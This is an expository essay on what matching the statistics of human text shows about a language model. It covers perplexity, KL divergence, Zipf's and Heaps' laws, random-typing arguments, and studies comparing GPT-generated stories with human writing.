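# What matching the statistics of human output does and does not show about a model

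## What it means for a model to match human text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. To make one, developers train a neural network on a very large body of writing, most of it human, adjusting the network so that it assigns that writing high probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. Because training fits the model to human text, people tend to judge the model by how well it fits. They check whether its words follow the same frequency laws as human writing, how well it predicts text outside its training data, or whether readers can tell its prose from a person's. From a good fit they often conclude that the model is competent, that it understands what it writes about, or that it will act as its makers intend. "Fit" can mean several different things, and how far those conclusions follow depends partly on which one is meant.

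### One token at a time

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a distribution, which assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model is given the opening "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute a new distribution for the next token. If the program draws "all", the model then assigns 0.77 to "the".

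The chain rule of probability turns these steps into a probability for a whole text. One multiplies together the probabilities that the tokens had when their turns came:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is exact, so a program that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every possible novel. Splitting the probability this way can change how difficult the computation is. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. A program that can write the sentence in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them, but one that completes it from left to right has to factor the number, and will fail if the number is large enough.

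### Loss, perplexity and divergence

To put a number on the fit, take a text of $n$ tokens that a person actually wrote, look up the probability $q$ that the model gave to each token when it came, and average the negative logarithms:

$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy. Suppose the four words of a short sentence had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2 they cost 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, nine bits in all, and the loss is 2.25 bits per word. Perplexity undoes the logarithm: $2^{2.25}$ is about 4.76, so the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 4.76 equally likely words each time. The chain rule leads to the same figure, since the whole sentence has probability 1/512 and the fourth root of 512 is 4.76. (With natural logarithms the loss is 1.56 nats, and $e^{1.56}$ is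 again 4.76.)

In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on 1.5 million more. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. The model that took the preceding word into account had a perplexity of 170, and the one that took the preceding two words into account had a perplexity of 109. Perplexities can be compared only between models with the same vocabulary.

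No model can bring the loss to zero, because human text is not fully predictable. Write $p$ for the distribution that the text really comes from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, usually KL divergence, measures how far the model lies from it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between the text's distribution $p$ and the model's distribution is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The expected loss is the entropy of $p$, which measures the unpredictability of the text, plus this divergence, both counted per token. For example, suppose a language has three colour words, with "red" appearing 80% of the time and "green" and "blue" 10% each. A model with exactly these probabilities has a KL divergence of zero but still has an expected loss of 0.92 bits per word, a perplexity of 1.89. A model that gives each colour a probability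 of one third has an expected loss of 1.58 bits per word, and the extra 0.66 bits is its KL divergence.

Nobody knows $p$, the true distribution of English text, so developers can measure the loss but not its two parts, the entropy of $p$ and the model's divergence from $p$. If the loss falls, they can conclude that the model has moved closer to human text, but they can't tell from the loss alone how far away it still is.

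### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tried to measure how unpredictable English is by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. After a wrong guess, the person learned the right letter and moved on to the next. In the example Shannon printed, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. The misses clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In another version, the guesser kept guessing each letter until they got it right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took a single guess and only eight took more than five.

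The list of guess numbers holds the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make all the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from it. The list is mostly 1s, so it compresses well. Shannon could calculate lower and upper limits on the entropy of English from the frequencies of 1s, 2s, 3s and so on. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, so by this estimate roughly three quarters of English is redundant.

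Shannon's samples were small, and he warned of considerable sampling error, but his range has held up well. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with four modern models and found losses within his limits at 100 characters of context. On web text, the losses kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, they were higher and seemed to level off. The lowest achievable loss thus depends on the kind of text and on how much context the predictor has.

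Shannon also generated text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before, which produced lines such as "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) treats these 1948 experiments as essentially next-token prediction. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky argued that word-chain models might be useful engineering but could not fully account for what people know about grammar, and for decades many linguists avoided statistical methods. According to Jurafsky and Martin, these methods were revived by work on speech recognition, where a program has to work out that a speaker said "back soonish" and not "bassoon dish". Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which worked on this problem in the 1970s, introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity".

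Prediction is a convenient training objective because each token in a text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Prediction also draws on many kinds of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin point out that completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and that naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about Virginia Woolf. A model trained on text that repeatedly refers to professors as "he" may also learn to associate professors with men.

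Predicting text well does not make a model resemble a person. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in web text. The participants got 29% right, against 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny even at the time, beat every participant, and people who had practised for about five hours did no better than the rest. Some of the gap may come from how tokens split words, since it narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words. But people also did worse than small models in a separate experiment, which estimated human perplexity from people's bets on pairs of candidate tokens. At the time, most researchers rated language models below people at answering questions and writing code, so skill at predicting text was not a measure of skill at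 those tasks.

### Temperature and post-training

The text a user sees may not follow the distribution that the model learned. One reason is temperature, a setting $T$ that developers or users choose when the model writes. The network first computes a raw score $s(w)$ for each token. In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, the program divides the scores by $T$ before it turns them into probabilities:

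$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{s(v)/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the learned distribution unchanged, while lower values sharpen it and higher ones flatten it. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% go to about 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and to about 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Text Generation* that sharp distributions tend to give repetitive text and flat ones incoherent text, and their sample at temperature 3 includes the phrase "within one half a planet west?". Whether a model's word statistics match human ones may therefore depend as much on the temperature as on the model.

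Post-training makes a bigger difference. To turn a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, into an assistant, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually with rewards for responses that people prefer or that solve a problem. The training on instructions still uses the next-token loss, but on responses that someone selected for being helpful. The rewards score each response individually, not how well the model matches a distribution, so the model would get the highest reward by putting all the probability on the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from what it was before the reward training.

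*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show how a model's training goal affects its output. A base model that completes a sentence about the next toss should write "heads" as often as people do in such sentences, which may be well over 60% of the time if writers favour the word. A model trained to answer correctly should say "heads" every time, and will be right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" only 60% of the time, it would be right just 52% of the time. Neither model's output probabilities need to equal the coin's, so either model may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't agree with actual frequencies. Only the base model's answer is meant to match human text. The assistants that most people use are post-trained, so the claim that "language models reproduce the statistics of human writing"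 applies to them loosely at best.

### Probable text and plausible text

"Matching human text" is ambiguous, even for a base model at temperature 1. It can mean that the model gives high probability to what people write, or that the model's output looks like something people wrote. If the KL divergence between the human and model distributions is exactly zero, both are true. Otherwise, a model can have either property without the other. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) proved this for images, and its constructions also apply to text.

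A program that stores a million human essays and prints one at random produces human writing, but it assigns probability zero to every essay outside the store, so its loss on a new essay is infinite. Real models can also reproduce their training text when they have little data. Jurafsky and Martin built a model of Shakespeare that chose each word based on the previous three, and it produced "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. After "It cannot be", the model had only seven possible next words.

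Suppose a program rolls a hundred-sided die before writing each text. On a 1 it uses an excellent language model, and on any other roll it prints random tokens, so about 99% of its texts are garbage. Yet it gives any human text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model would, so its loss over the entire text is higher by no more than $\log 100$, or about 4.61 nats. Spread over an essay of 1,000 tokens, that would raise a perplexity of 10 to at most 10.05, and over a novel the increase would be too small to notice.

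Nobody would build this program, but it does predict human text well. Random tokens would almost never produce the opening of a real essay, so after a few human words the program's probabilities settle on those of the excellent model. Nearly all of the penalty therefore falls at the start. For the same reason, the program would work well for a user who supplies a human-written prompt. Researchers measure loss on text that people wrote, whereas a model generating text has to continue from its own earlier tokens, and the two situations can differ. Cao and Vempala prove a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a low loss does carry over to generated text.

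### Three kinds of evidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) classes evidence that comes only from a model's inputs and outputs as behavioural. Loss and samples are both evidence of this kind. The paper's example is a test from child psychology, in which a boy, Maxi, has chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The model has to say where Maxi will look for it. A model that answers "blue" may be tracking what Maxi believes, repeating an answer from its training data, or following some surface cue. Altering the story, say by giving the cupboards transparent doors, rules out some of these explanations, but the evidence is still indirect.

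Representational evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some fact from these activations. If a probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, that is evidence that the model encodes the difference. But a powerful probe may have learned to solve the task itself, and a model may encode information that doesn't affect its answers.

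Researchers can get mechanistic evidence of whether the information plays a part by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. If shifting the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer "green", that belief is probably one cause of the answer. Zhu and colleagues came close to this in 2024, in work reviewed by van Duijn and colleagues. In two small models, their probes could distinguish a character's belief from the actual state of affairs. Steering the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on such tasks, including some for which they had trained no probe. Such results are scarce because they require access to the model's weights, and most concern small models and narrow tasks.

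Behavioural evidence can also understate what a model can do. A base model may fail a test because it does not answer in the required format, even though it assigns the correct ending a higher probability than the other possible endings. Psychologists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion, and the distinction applies to models too.

A statistical match between a model's outputs and human text is behavioural evidence about the texts compared. How much it supports the conclusion that the model is competent, understands, or is aligned depends on how many other ways there are to produce the same match. Competence requires getting tasks right, including on inputs unlike the training data (out of distribution). Understanding, in the sense that experiments can test, requires the model to produce its answers from some internal representation of the things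 the text is about. An aligned model acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody thought to test.

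## Word-frequency laws, which random typing also obeys

Researchers can compare the word frequencies of two texts without understanding either one. Take a long text, count how often each word occurs, and rank the words from the most frequent down. When Yang (2013), in *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, did this for a collection of English, "the" came first with almost 70,000 occurrences and "of" came second with just over 36,000, roughly half as many. The pattern continues down the list and has the name Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. The frequency $f$ of the word at rank $r$ is roughly

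$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1$$

so the tenth word should occur about a tenth as often as the first. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and for Yang's 1,000 most frequent words the slope was −0.98. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot got a closer fit by replacing $r$ with $r + 2.7$. According to Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, the approximate pattern turns up in every language, including Meroitic, an extinct language that nobody has yet translated.

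Heaps' law describes how a text's vocabulary grows. After $n$ words, the number of different words is roughly

$$V(n) \propto n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1$$

With an exponent of 0.8, a text ten times as long has only about 6.3 times as many different words, because writers mostly reuse words.

### A monkey at a typewriter

Zipf thought his law came from a compromise between the efforts of speakers and listeners. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce much the same word-frequency curve. *Modelling Zipfian Distributions in Language* quotes Miller's conclusion that the rule follows from simple assumptions, "without appeal to least effort".

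Suppose the typewriter has $m$ letters and a space bar. Each keystroke is independent, and the monkey hits the space bar with probability $q$ and each letter with probability $(1-q)/m$. A "word" is any run of letters between spaces. Miller used 26 letters and a space probability of 0.18, similar to that of English, so each letter had a probability of 0.82/26, or about 0.0315. If we ignore the empty words between consecutive spaces, the most frequent words are as follows.

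| Letters in the word | Number of such words | Ranks | Frequency of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 in 144 |
| 2 | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1 in 4,580 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1 in 145,000 |

Each added letter makes a particular word about 32 times rarer, because the monkey has to hit one more correct key, and multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Frequency therefore falls by nearly the same factor as rank rises, so the exponent is near 1.

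The general derivation takes three steps, which Perline (2015), in *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent*, sets out in full. A particular word of $k$ letters has a probability proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{m}\right)^{k}$$

All shorter words are more frequent and so rank ahead of it. There are $m^k$ words of length $k$, and the shorter ones add only a constant factor to the count, so its rank $r$ is of the order of $m^k$. Turned around, this gives $k \approx \log_m r$. Substituting that into the probability gives

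$$P(r) \propto \left(\frac{1-q}{m}\right)^{\log_m r} = r^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-q}}{\ln m}$$

For Miller's numbers, $\alpha = 1 + 0.198/3.258$, or about 1.06. A larger alphabet brings the exponent closer to 1.

With equal letter probabilities, the graph is a staircase because all words of the same length are equally frequent. The staircase stays between two parallel straight lines however far it extends. Wentian Li's 1992 proof, which leaves out empty words, also relates the probability of a word of a given length to its rank by a power law. Unequal letter frequencies, like those in real text, hardly change the exponent. Perline divided a line at 25 random points and used the lengths of the 26 pieces as letter probabilities. The steps smoothed out and the slope stayed close to −1. He proved that the exponent approaches −1 as the alphabet grows, for a broad class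 of methods of choosing the points.

The monkey's vocabulary also grows more slowly than its text. In *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, Berman (2025) derives a critical word length:

$$k^{*} \approx \frac{\ln(Nq^2)}{\ln m - \ln(1-q)}$$

In a text of $N$ keystrokes, words shorter than $k^*$ letters typically occur many times, and longer ones mostly occur once or never. For a million keystrokes and Miller's numbers, $k^*$ is almost exactly 3. The exponent in Heaps' law follows from the one in Zipf's law. In a text of $n$ words, the expected count of the word of rank $r$ is proportional to $n r^{-\alpha}$. A word is likely to have appeared once its expected count reaches about one, which happens for ranks up to roughly $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 1.06, the monkey's vocabulary grows as about $n^{0.94}$.

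A monkey typing at random knows no words and has nothing to communicate, so a text can follow Zipf's law without meaning anything. Berman applies this to language models. A model trained on real text learns roughly the right token frequencies, so its output shows a Zipf-like curve, but the curve is not evidence that the model understands language. Evidence of understanding has to come from things random typing can't produce, such as grammatical sentences or consistent facts about the world.

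### How closely random typing fits

Miller's result concerns the general shape of the curve, and real texts differ from random typing in the details. In *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010) complain that the popular arguments against Zipf's law had assumed a good fit between random and real texts without comparing their curves. They took ten English works, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (27,342 words) to *Ulysses* (269,589 words), and generated random texts with the same number of words. In some of these texts all characters were equally likely, and in others the probability of a space, or of every character, came from the book itself.

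Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg calculated the number of different words in each text, the average rank, and the spread of the ranks. Every real book differed from every kind of random text on all three measures, by at least 36.8 standard deviations. A gap that large has a probability below about 1 in 1,350, whatever the shape of the distribution. In most of the comparisons, the real book had fewer different words than the random texts. Their explanation is that writers take most of their words from a stock they already know and can't invent many without losing their readers. They did not try every possible setting of the random typewriter, so they could not rule out that some setting fits.

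This is a good argument against random typing as an explanation of human word frequencies. It is weaker support for treating Zipf's law as a sign of meaning, because people who cite the law usually mean the approximate straight line, which random typing also produces. Piantadosi gives an even simpler example. If text is split at the letter "e" instead of at spaces, so that "the best of them" becomes "th", " b", "st of th" and "m", the pieces still follow a near-Zipfian curve.

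Piantadosi also found that the law fits less closely than it appears to in the usual graphs. Researchers normally take a word's rank and its frequency from the same text, so a word that happens to occur unusually often in that text also moves up in rank. Even if all words were equally common, a graph made this way would slope down. He instead randomly divided the word counts in a collection of American English into two halves and took the ranks from one half and the frequencies from the other. The curve kept its overall shape, but it had many small bumps that no simple formula would capture.

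As for why people's words follow the law, Piantadosi reviews a long list of proposals and finds none of them adequate:

- **Reuse.** If writers tend to repeat words in proportion to how often they have already used them, a Zipfian curve results. Piantadosi thinks words recur mainly because the topic does.
- **Efficient communication.** One model balances the costs to speaker and listener with a single parameter. It yields Zipf's law when the parameter is 0.41 but not when it is 0.3 or 0.5.
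- **The organisation of meanings.** The law could come from the way languages divide the world into categories. But it also holds roughly for the names of the months, planets and chemical elements, where languages had little choice.

Random typing explains some of the evidence less well. Across 17 languages, words for the same basic meanings tend to have similar frequencies, which random typing can't explain because it makes frequency depend only on spelling. In another test, Piantadosi asked 25 people to write at least 2,000 words about eight aliens with invented names, such as Wug and Blicket. The instructions didn't make any alien more important than the others, but the average frequencies of the names were still near-Zipfian.

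In a 1968 reply to Miller, which Piantadosi cites, Davis Howes accepted the mathematics but pointed out that it explains human language only if people produce words the way a randomly typing monkey does, and they plainly don't. Howes and Miller can both be right, since people follow the law at least partly for reasons to do with meaning, and random typing produces the same law without any meaning. Because so many processes lead to the same curve, Piantadosi considers a theory's ability to derive the law very weak evidence for that theory. For the same reason, a language model's output following the law is very weak evidence that the model produces words the way people do.

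### Meaningless texts with the right statistics

A closer match to human word frequencies would not change this. Shuffling all the words of a novel leaves every word's frequency unchanged, so the shuffled text passes any word-frequency test that the novel passes, including those the monkey failed. Shuffling destroys the order of the words, so a natural next step is to measure order as well.

One such measure detects correlations over hundreds or thousands of words. Researchers replace each word with its frequency rank and compute a running total of the deviations from the average rank. They then split this total into windows of length $L$, remove the trend from each window and measure the remaining fluctuation, which grows as a power of $L$. An exponent of 0.5 means that there are no long-range correlations, and shuffled texts have exponents near this value. Human texts usually fall between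 0.6 and 0.8, since writers stay with a topic for a while and return to it later.

Montemurro and Degli Esposti (2026), in *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, worked out how to match both statistics with a meaningless sequence. Their program does the following:

1. It counts the words in the original text.
2. It generates one random number for each word position, using a type of noise with long-range correlations.
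3. It sorts the numbers. If "the" occurs 10,000 times in the original, the first 10,000 numbers in the sorted list become "the", the next block becomes the second most frequent word, and so on.
4. It puts the positions back in their original order.

The result has exactly the original word counts. Turning numbers into words weakens the correlations somewhat, so the program tries different strengths of noise until the exponent matches the original's. Montemurro and Degli Esposti did this for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Newton's *Principia* in Latin, and the artificial texts matched the books on both measures. The method also worked on a fruit fly chromosome, whose DNA has an exponent of about 0.65.

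The artificial *Origin of Species* has the same words as Darwin's, in the same proportions and with realistic fluctuations over long stretches, but it has no grammar or argument. Montemurro and Degli Esposti intend such texts as a baseline. A researcher who finds a pattern in a real text can check whether the artificial version also has it. If it does, word frequencies and long-range correlations are enough to account for the pattern. The same check would work on a language model's output.

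### Language models at different temperatures

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, found that most modern language models fail these easy tests at most temperatures.

He first measured human texts, using works such as *Moby-Dick*, *War and Peace* and the *Critique of Pure Reason* in five languages each. Since models at high temperatures produce strings that don't divide sensibly into words, he also counted tokens. The averages were close to the textbook values, with standard deviations in brackets:

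| | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zipf exponent | 0.981 (0.063) | 1.006 (0.05) |
| Heaps exponent | 0.855 (0.047) | 0.801 (0.02) |

He then generated texts of at least 24,000 tokens with eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from Alibaba (Qwen 2.5), Meta (Llama 3), IBM (Granite 3.1) and Mistral (Mixtral), and ranged from about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each text started from a single random token. He varied the temperature in steps of 0.1, from 0.4 up to 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the model.

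At low temperatures the text soon degenerated and new tokens stopped appearing. Because many of the vocabulary curves were far from a power law, Mikhaylovskiy did not fit Heaps' law to them. Instead, he divided the number of tokens that first appear in the second half of a text by the number that first appear in the first half. (The paper describes the ratio the other way round, but its values only make sense in this order.) The ratio averaged 0.17 for human texts. For Zipf's law he measured the average percentage error of the best-fitting power law, which was about 16% for human texts. The base models fell into three groups.

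| Base models | Temperature at which the vocabulary ratio peaks | Temperature of the best fit to Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (four sizes), Granite (two sizes), Llama 1B | 1, at about the human value | 1.0 to 1.2, about as good as human text |
| Mixtral | 1, well above the human value | 1.0 to 1.2, about as good as human text |
| Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | About 2, below the human value | 1.3 to 1.5, worse than human text |

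One would expect a peak near 1, since that setting leaves the learned distribution unchanged and the training text follows both laws. Mikhaylovskiy draws an analogy with physics, where power laws often appear at the point where a material changes from an ordered state to a disordered one. On this view, the models' output changes from repetitive text to gibberish, with a narrow range in between where its statistics are human-like.

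But the human ratio of 0.17 may be a poor target for the models. If vocabulary followed a strict power law with an exponent of 0.80, the ratio would be $2^{0.8} - 1$, or 0.74. Mikhaylovskiy's graphs show the number of distinct tokens levelling off in long books, partly because a tokenizer has a limited number of tokens. If he measured whole books, a model that reaches 0.17 within 24,000 tokens runs out of new tokens much sooner than a human author would.

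He found no relation between a base model's size and the temperature at which it fitted best. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters did best at about the same temperature as one with 32 billion, although the larger model is far more capable. The statistic is therefore not much use as a measure of competence, since it can't be used to tell a weak Qwen model from a strong one. The smallest Llama model behaved differently from the three larger ones, however, so size may have some effect within a family.

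After instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, all the models fitted Zipf's law best at a higher temperature than before. The shift was small for Llama, Granite and Mixtral and large for Qwen. Mikhaylovskiy attributes it to tuning, which narrows the models' distributions, an effect that a higher temperature partly undoes. The peak of the vocabulary ratio also moved up in most models, though it moved down in Llama 3B. Prompting the smaller models with a 2,000-token passage from *Tom Sawyer* made little difference to how well they fitted Zipf's law.

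At high temperatures, small models wrote gibberish, and Mikhaylovskiy reports that its statistical properties were "indiscernible from natural texts". He based this on graphs of vocabulary growth and gives no formal test. In many models the gibberish mostly repeated earlier tokens, which lowered the ratio, but some of the curves did look like those of human text. So a language model, like Miller's monkey, can match a statistical law of human writing with text that nobody could read.

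### When a text fails the test

Failing one of these laws is more informative than meeting it, because nearly all human texts roughly meet them and so do many meaningless ones. To take hypothetical numbers, if 95% of human-like texts and 80% of meaningless texts passed a loose test of Zipf's law, a pass would multiply the odds that a text is human-like by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A failure would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.20, or a quarter.

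The test does have to be loose, because most English books fail a strict one. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) applied strict statistical tests to some 31,000 texts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Even the best-fitting version of the law passed for only a little over 40% of them. A narrow failure on a strict test therefore doesn't distinguish a model's text from human writing. A failure is informative when it is large compared with the differences among human texts, as when a model stops producing new tokens after a few pages.

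A very poor fit to the word-frequency laws is good evidence that the output does not follow the distribution of human text, and the way the fit fails can help researchers find the cause. If the vocabulary stops growing, the model is probably stuck in a loop. If the fit is poor at one temperature and good at another, the temperature setting is the cause, and the model may have learned the distribution well. The larger Llamas fitted worse than human text at every temperature Mikhaylovskiy tried, which suggests a problem in the models or in how he ran them (he used compressed versions to save memory). Word counts miss many faults, including sentences that recur too often, which researchers can detect by counting repeated sequences.

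A model's failure to follow these laws is much weaker evidence that it lacks competence. In Mikhaylovskiy's experiment, instruction tuning, which developers use to make models more useful, moved their output away from human word statistics at ordinary temperatures. A model that answers a question correctly in the same few words every time would fit both laws poorly.

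## Novels written by GPT models compared with human novels

In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) counted the sequences that recur in long stories by four of OpenAI's GPT models and in human texts of the same lengths. The stories by GPT-5, the most capable of the four models, differed most from the human texts.

### From "banana" to entropy

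Call any run of $m$ consecutive characters a block. The word "banana" has five blocks of two letters: ba, an, na, an and na. Only three of them are different, so two are repeats. In general, a text of $n$ characters has $T_m = n - m + 1$ blocks of length $m$. If $K_m$ of them are different, the number of repeats is

$$D_m = T_m - K_m$$

In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of 586,533 characters by Margaret Pedler, some blocks of almost 60 characters occur more than once. In a shuffled version of the novel, the longest repeated blocks are much shorter.

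Longer texts have more repeats simply because they are longer, so Tanaka-Ishii converts the counts into a measure of entropy. If $p_w$ is the probability of block $w$, the expected number of repeats in a long text is approximately

$$E[D_m] \approx \frac{T_m^2}{2} \sum_{w} p_w^2 \;-\; \frac{T_m^3}{6} \sum_{w} p_w^3 \;+\; \cdots$$

The repeats therefore depend on the sums of the squares, cubes and higher powers of the block probabilities. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is the logarithm of one of these sums, suitably scaled:

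$$H_\alpha(m) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log_2 \sum_{w} p_w^{\alpha}$$

At order 2, the sum is the probability that two blocks picked at random are the same. For "banana" this is $(1/5)^2 + (2/5)^2 + (2/5)^2$, or 0.36. The entropy is then 1.47 bits, the same as for about 2.8 equally common blocks. Higher orders give more weight to common blocks. For real texts, Tanaka-Ishii leaves out blocks that occur fewer than $\alpha$ times.

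The next step is to see how fast the entropy grows as the blocks get longer. With tosses of a fair coin, each extra toss adds one bit. In a text that keeps reusing names and phrases, the start of a block often settles how it continues, so extra characters add less and less. A finite text also can't contain every block that its author might have written. Tanaka-Ishii corrects for this, using the share of blocks that are repeats, and obtains an estimate of $S_m$, the effective number of possible blocks. She then fits two curves to it:

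$$\log_2 S_m \propto m^{\beta} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log_2 S_m \propto (\log_2 m)^{\gamma}$$

A higher $\beta$ or $\gamma$ means faster growth, which she interprets as less reuse of earlier material. Human texts lie near the boundary between the two curves, and neither curve fits clearly better across all of them.

### Four models and their human counterparts

Tanaka-Ishii asked each model for a story of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts, and collected 100 stories per model. The average length ranged from about 35,000 characters (a short story) for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 601,000 (a long novel) for GPT-5. For each model she drew 100 human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg. The average exponents at order 2 were as follows.

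| Model | $\beta$, model | $\beta$, human | $\gamma$, model | $\gamma$, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

Tanaka-Ishii describes the human exponents as stable and the GPT exponents as rising with model size. However, GPT-5-mini has a slightly higher $\beta$ than GPT-5. The human $\gamma$ also drifts upward in longer texts, so length probably accounts for part of the rise in the models' $\gamma$. Compared with human texts of matching length, the models still move in one direction, with GPT-3.5 Turbo below the human values, GPT-4o-mini close to them, and the two GPT-5 models well above. With GPT-5's exponent, doubling the length of a block multiplies $\log_2 S_m$ by 1.40, compared with 1.29 for the matching human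 texts.

These are differences between averages. The human values of $\beta$ have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so GPT-5's average is about one standard deviation above the human one, and many human books score as high. The values for GPT-5's stories vary about half as much. Some of the human spread may come from the sample, which could include books in any language with an alphabet.

An older measure uses only the longest sequence that occurs twice in a text. The length of that sequence grows roughly as $(\log_2 n)^{\eta}$, where $n$ is the length of the text and $\eta$ is near 1 for random text. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more repetitive than people, with an average $\eta$ of 3.8 against 2.9. GPT-5 averaged 2.1 against 2.5 for the human texts matched to it, which Tanaka-Ishii considers comparable, though the human texts varied about twice as much. The measure is unstable because it depends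 on a single extreme value, and she couldn't estimate it for seven of the 100 human texts matched to GPT-5. A model can therefore resemble human writers on one measure of repetition but not on another.

Tanaka-Ishii suggests that GPT models rely more on local structure and refer back less to what they have already established, perhaps because of next-token training or limited use of context. But she says that her analysis is descriptive and does not identify a cause, and that she did not design the measure to track task performance. The models differ in generation as well as size, and a story a model writes in 20 instalments may reuse less for that reason alone. She found the same upward trend in GPT essays and scientific articles, but did not compare them with human texts.

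### When models repeated themselves

A few years earlier, people usually complained that language models repeated themselves too much. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue 5,000 web documents, with various methods for choosing the tokens. They then used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each result, and counted the passages that ended in a loop.

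| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | Zipf exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.93 |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% | 1.00 |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.94 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.93 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.95 |

Beam search tracks several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable passage overall. When Holtzman and colleagues used it to continue the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Nearly three in ten of its passages ended in a loop, yet the Zipf exponent of its text was almost the same as that of human text.

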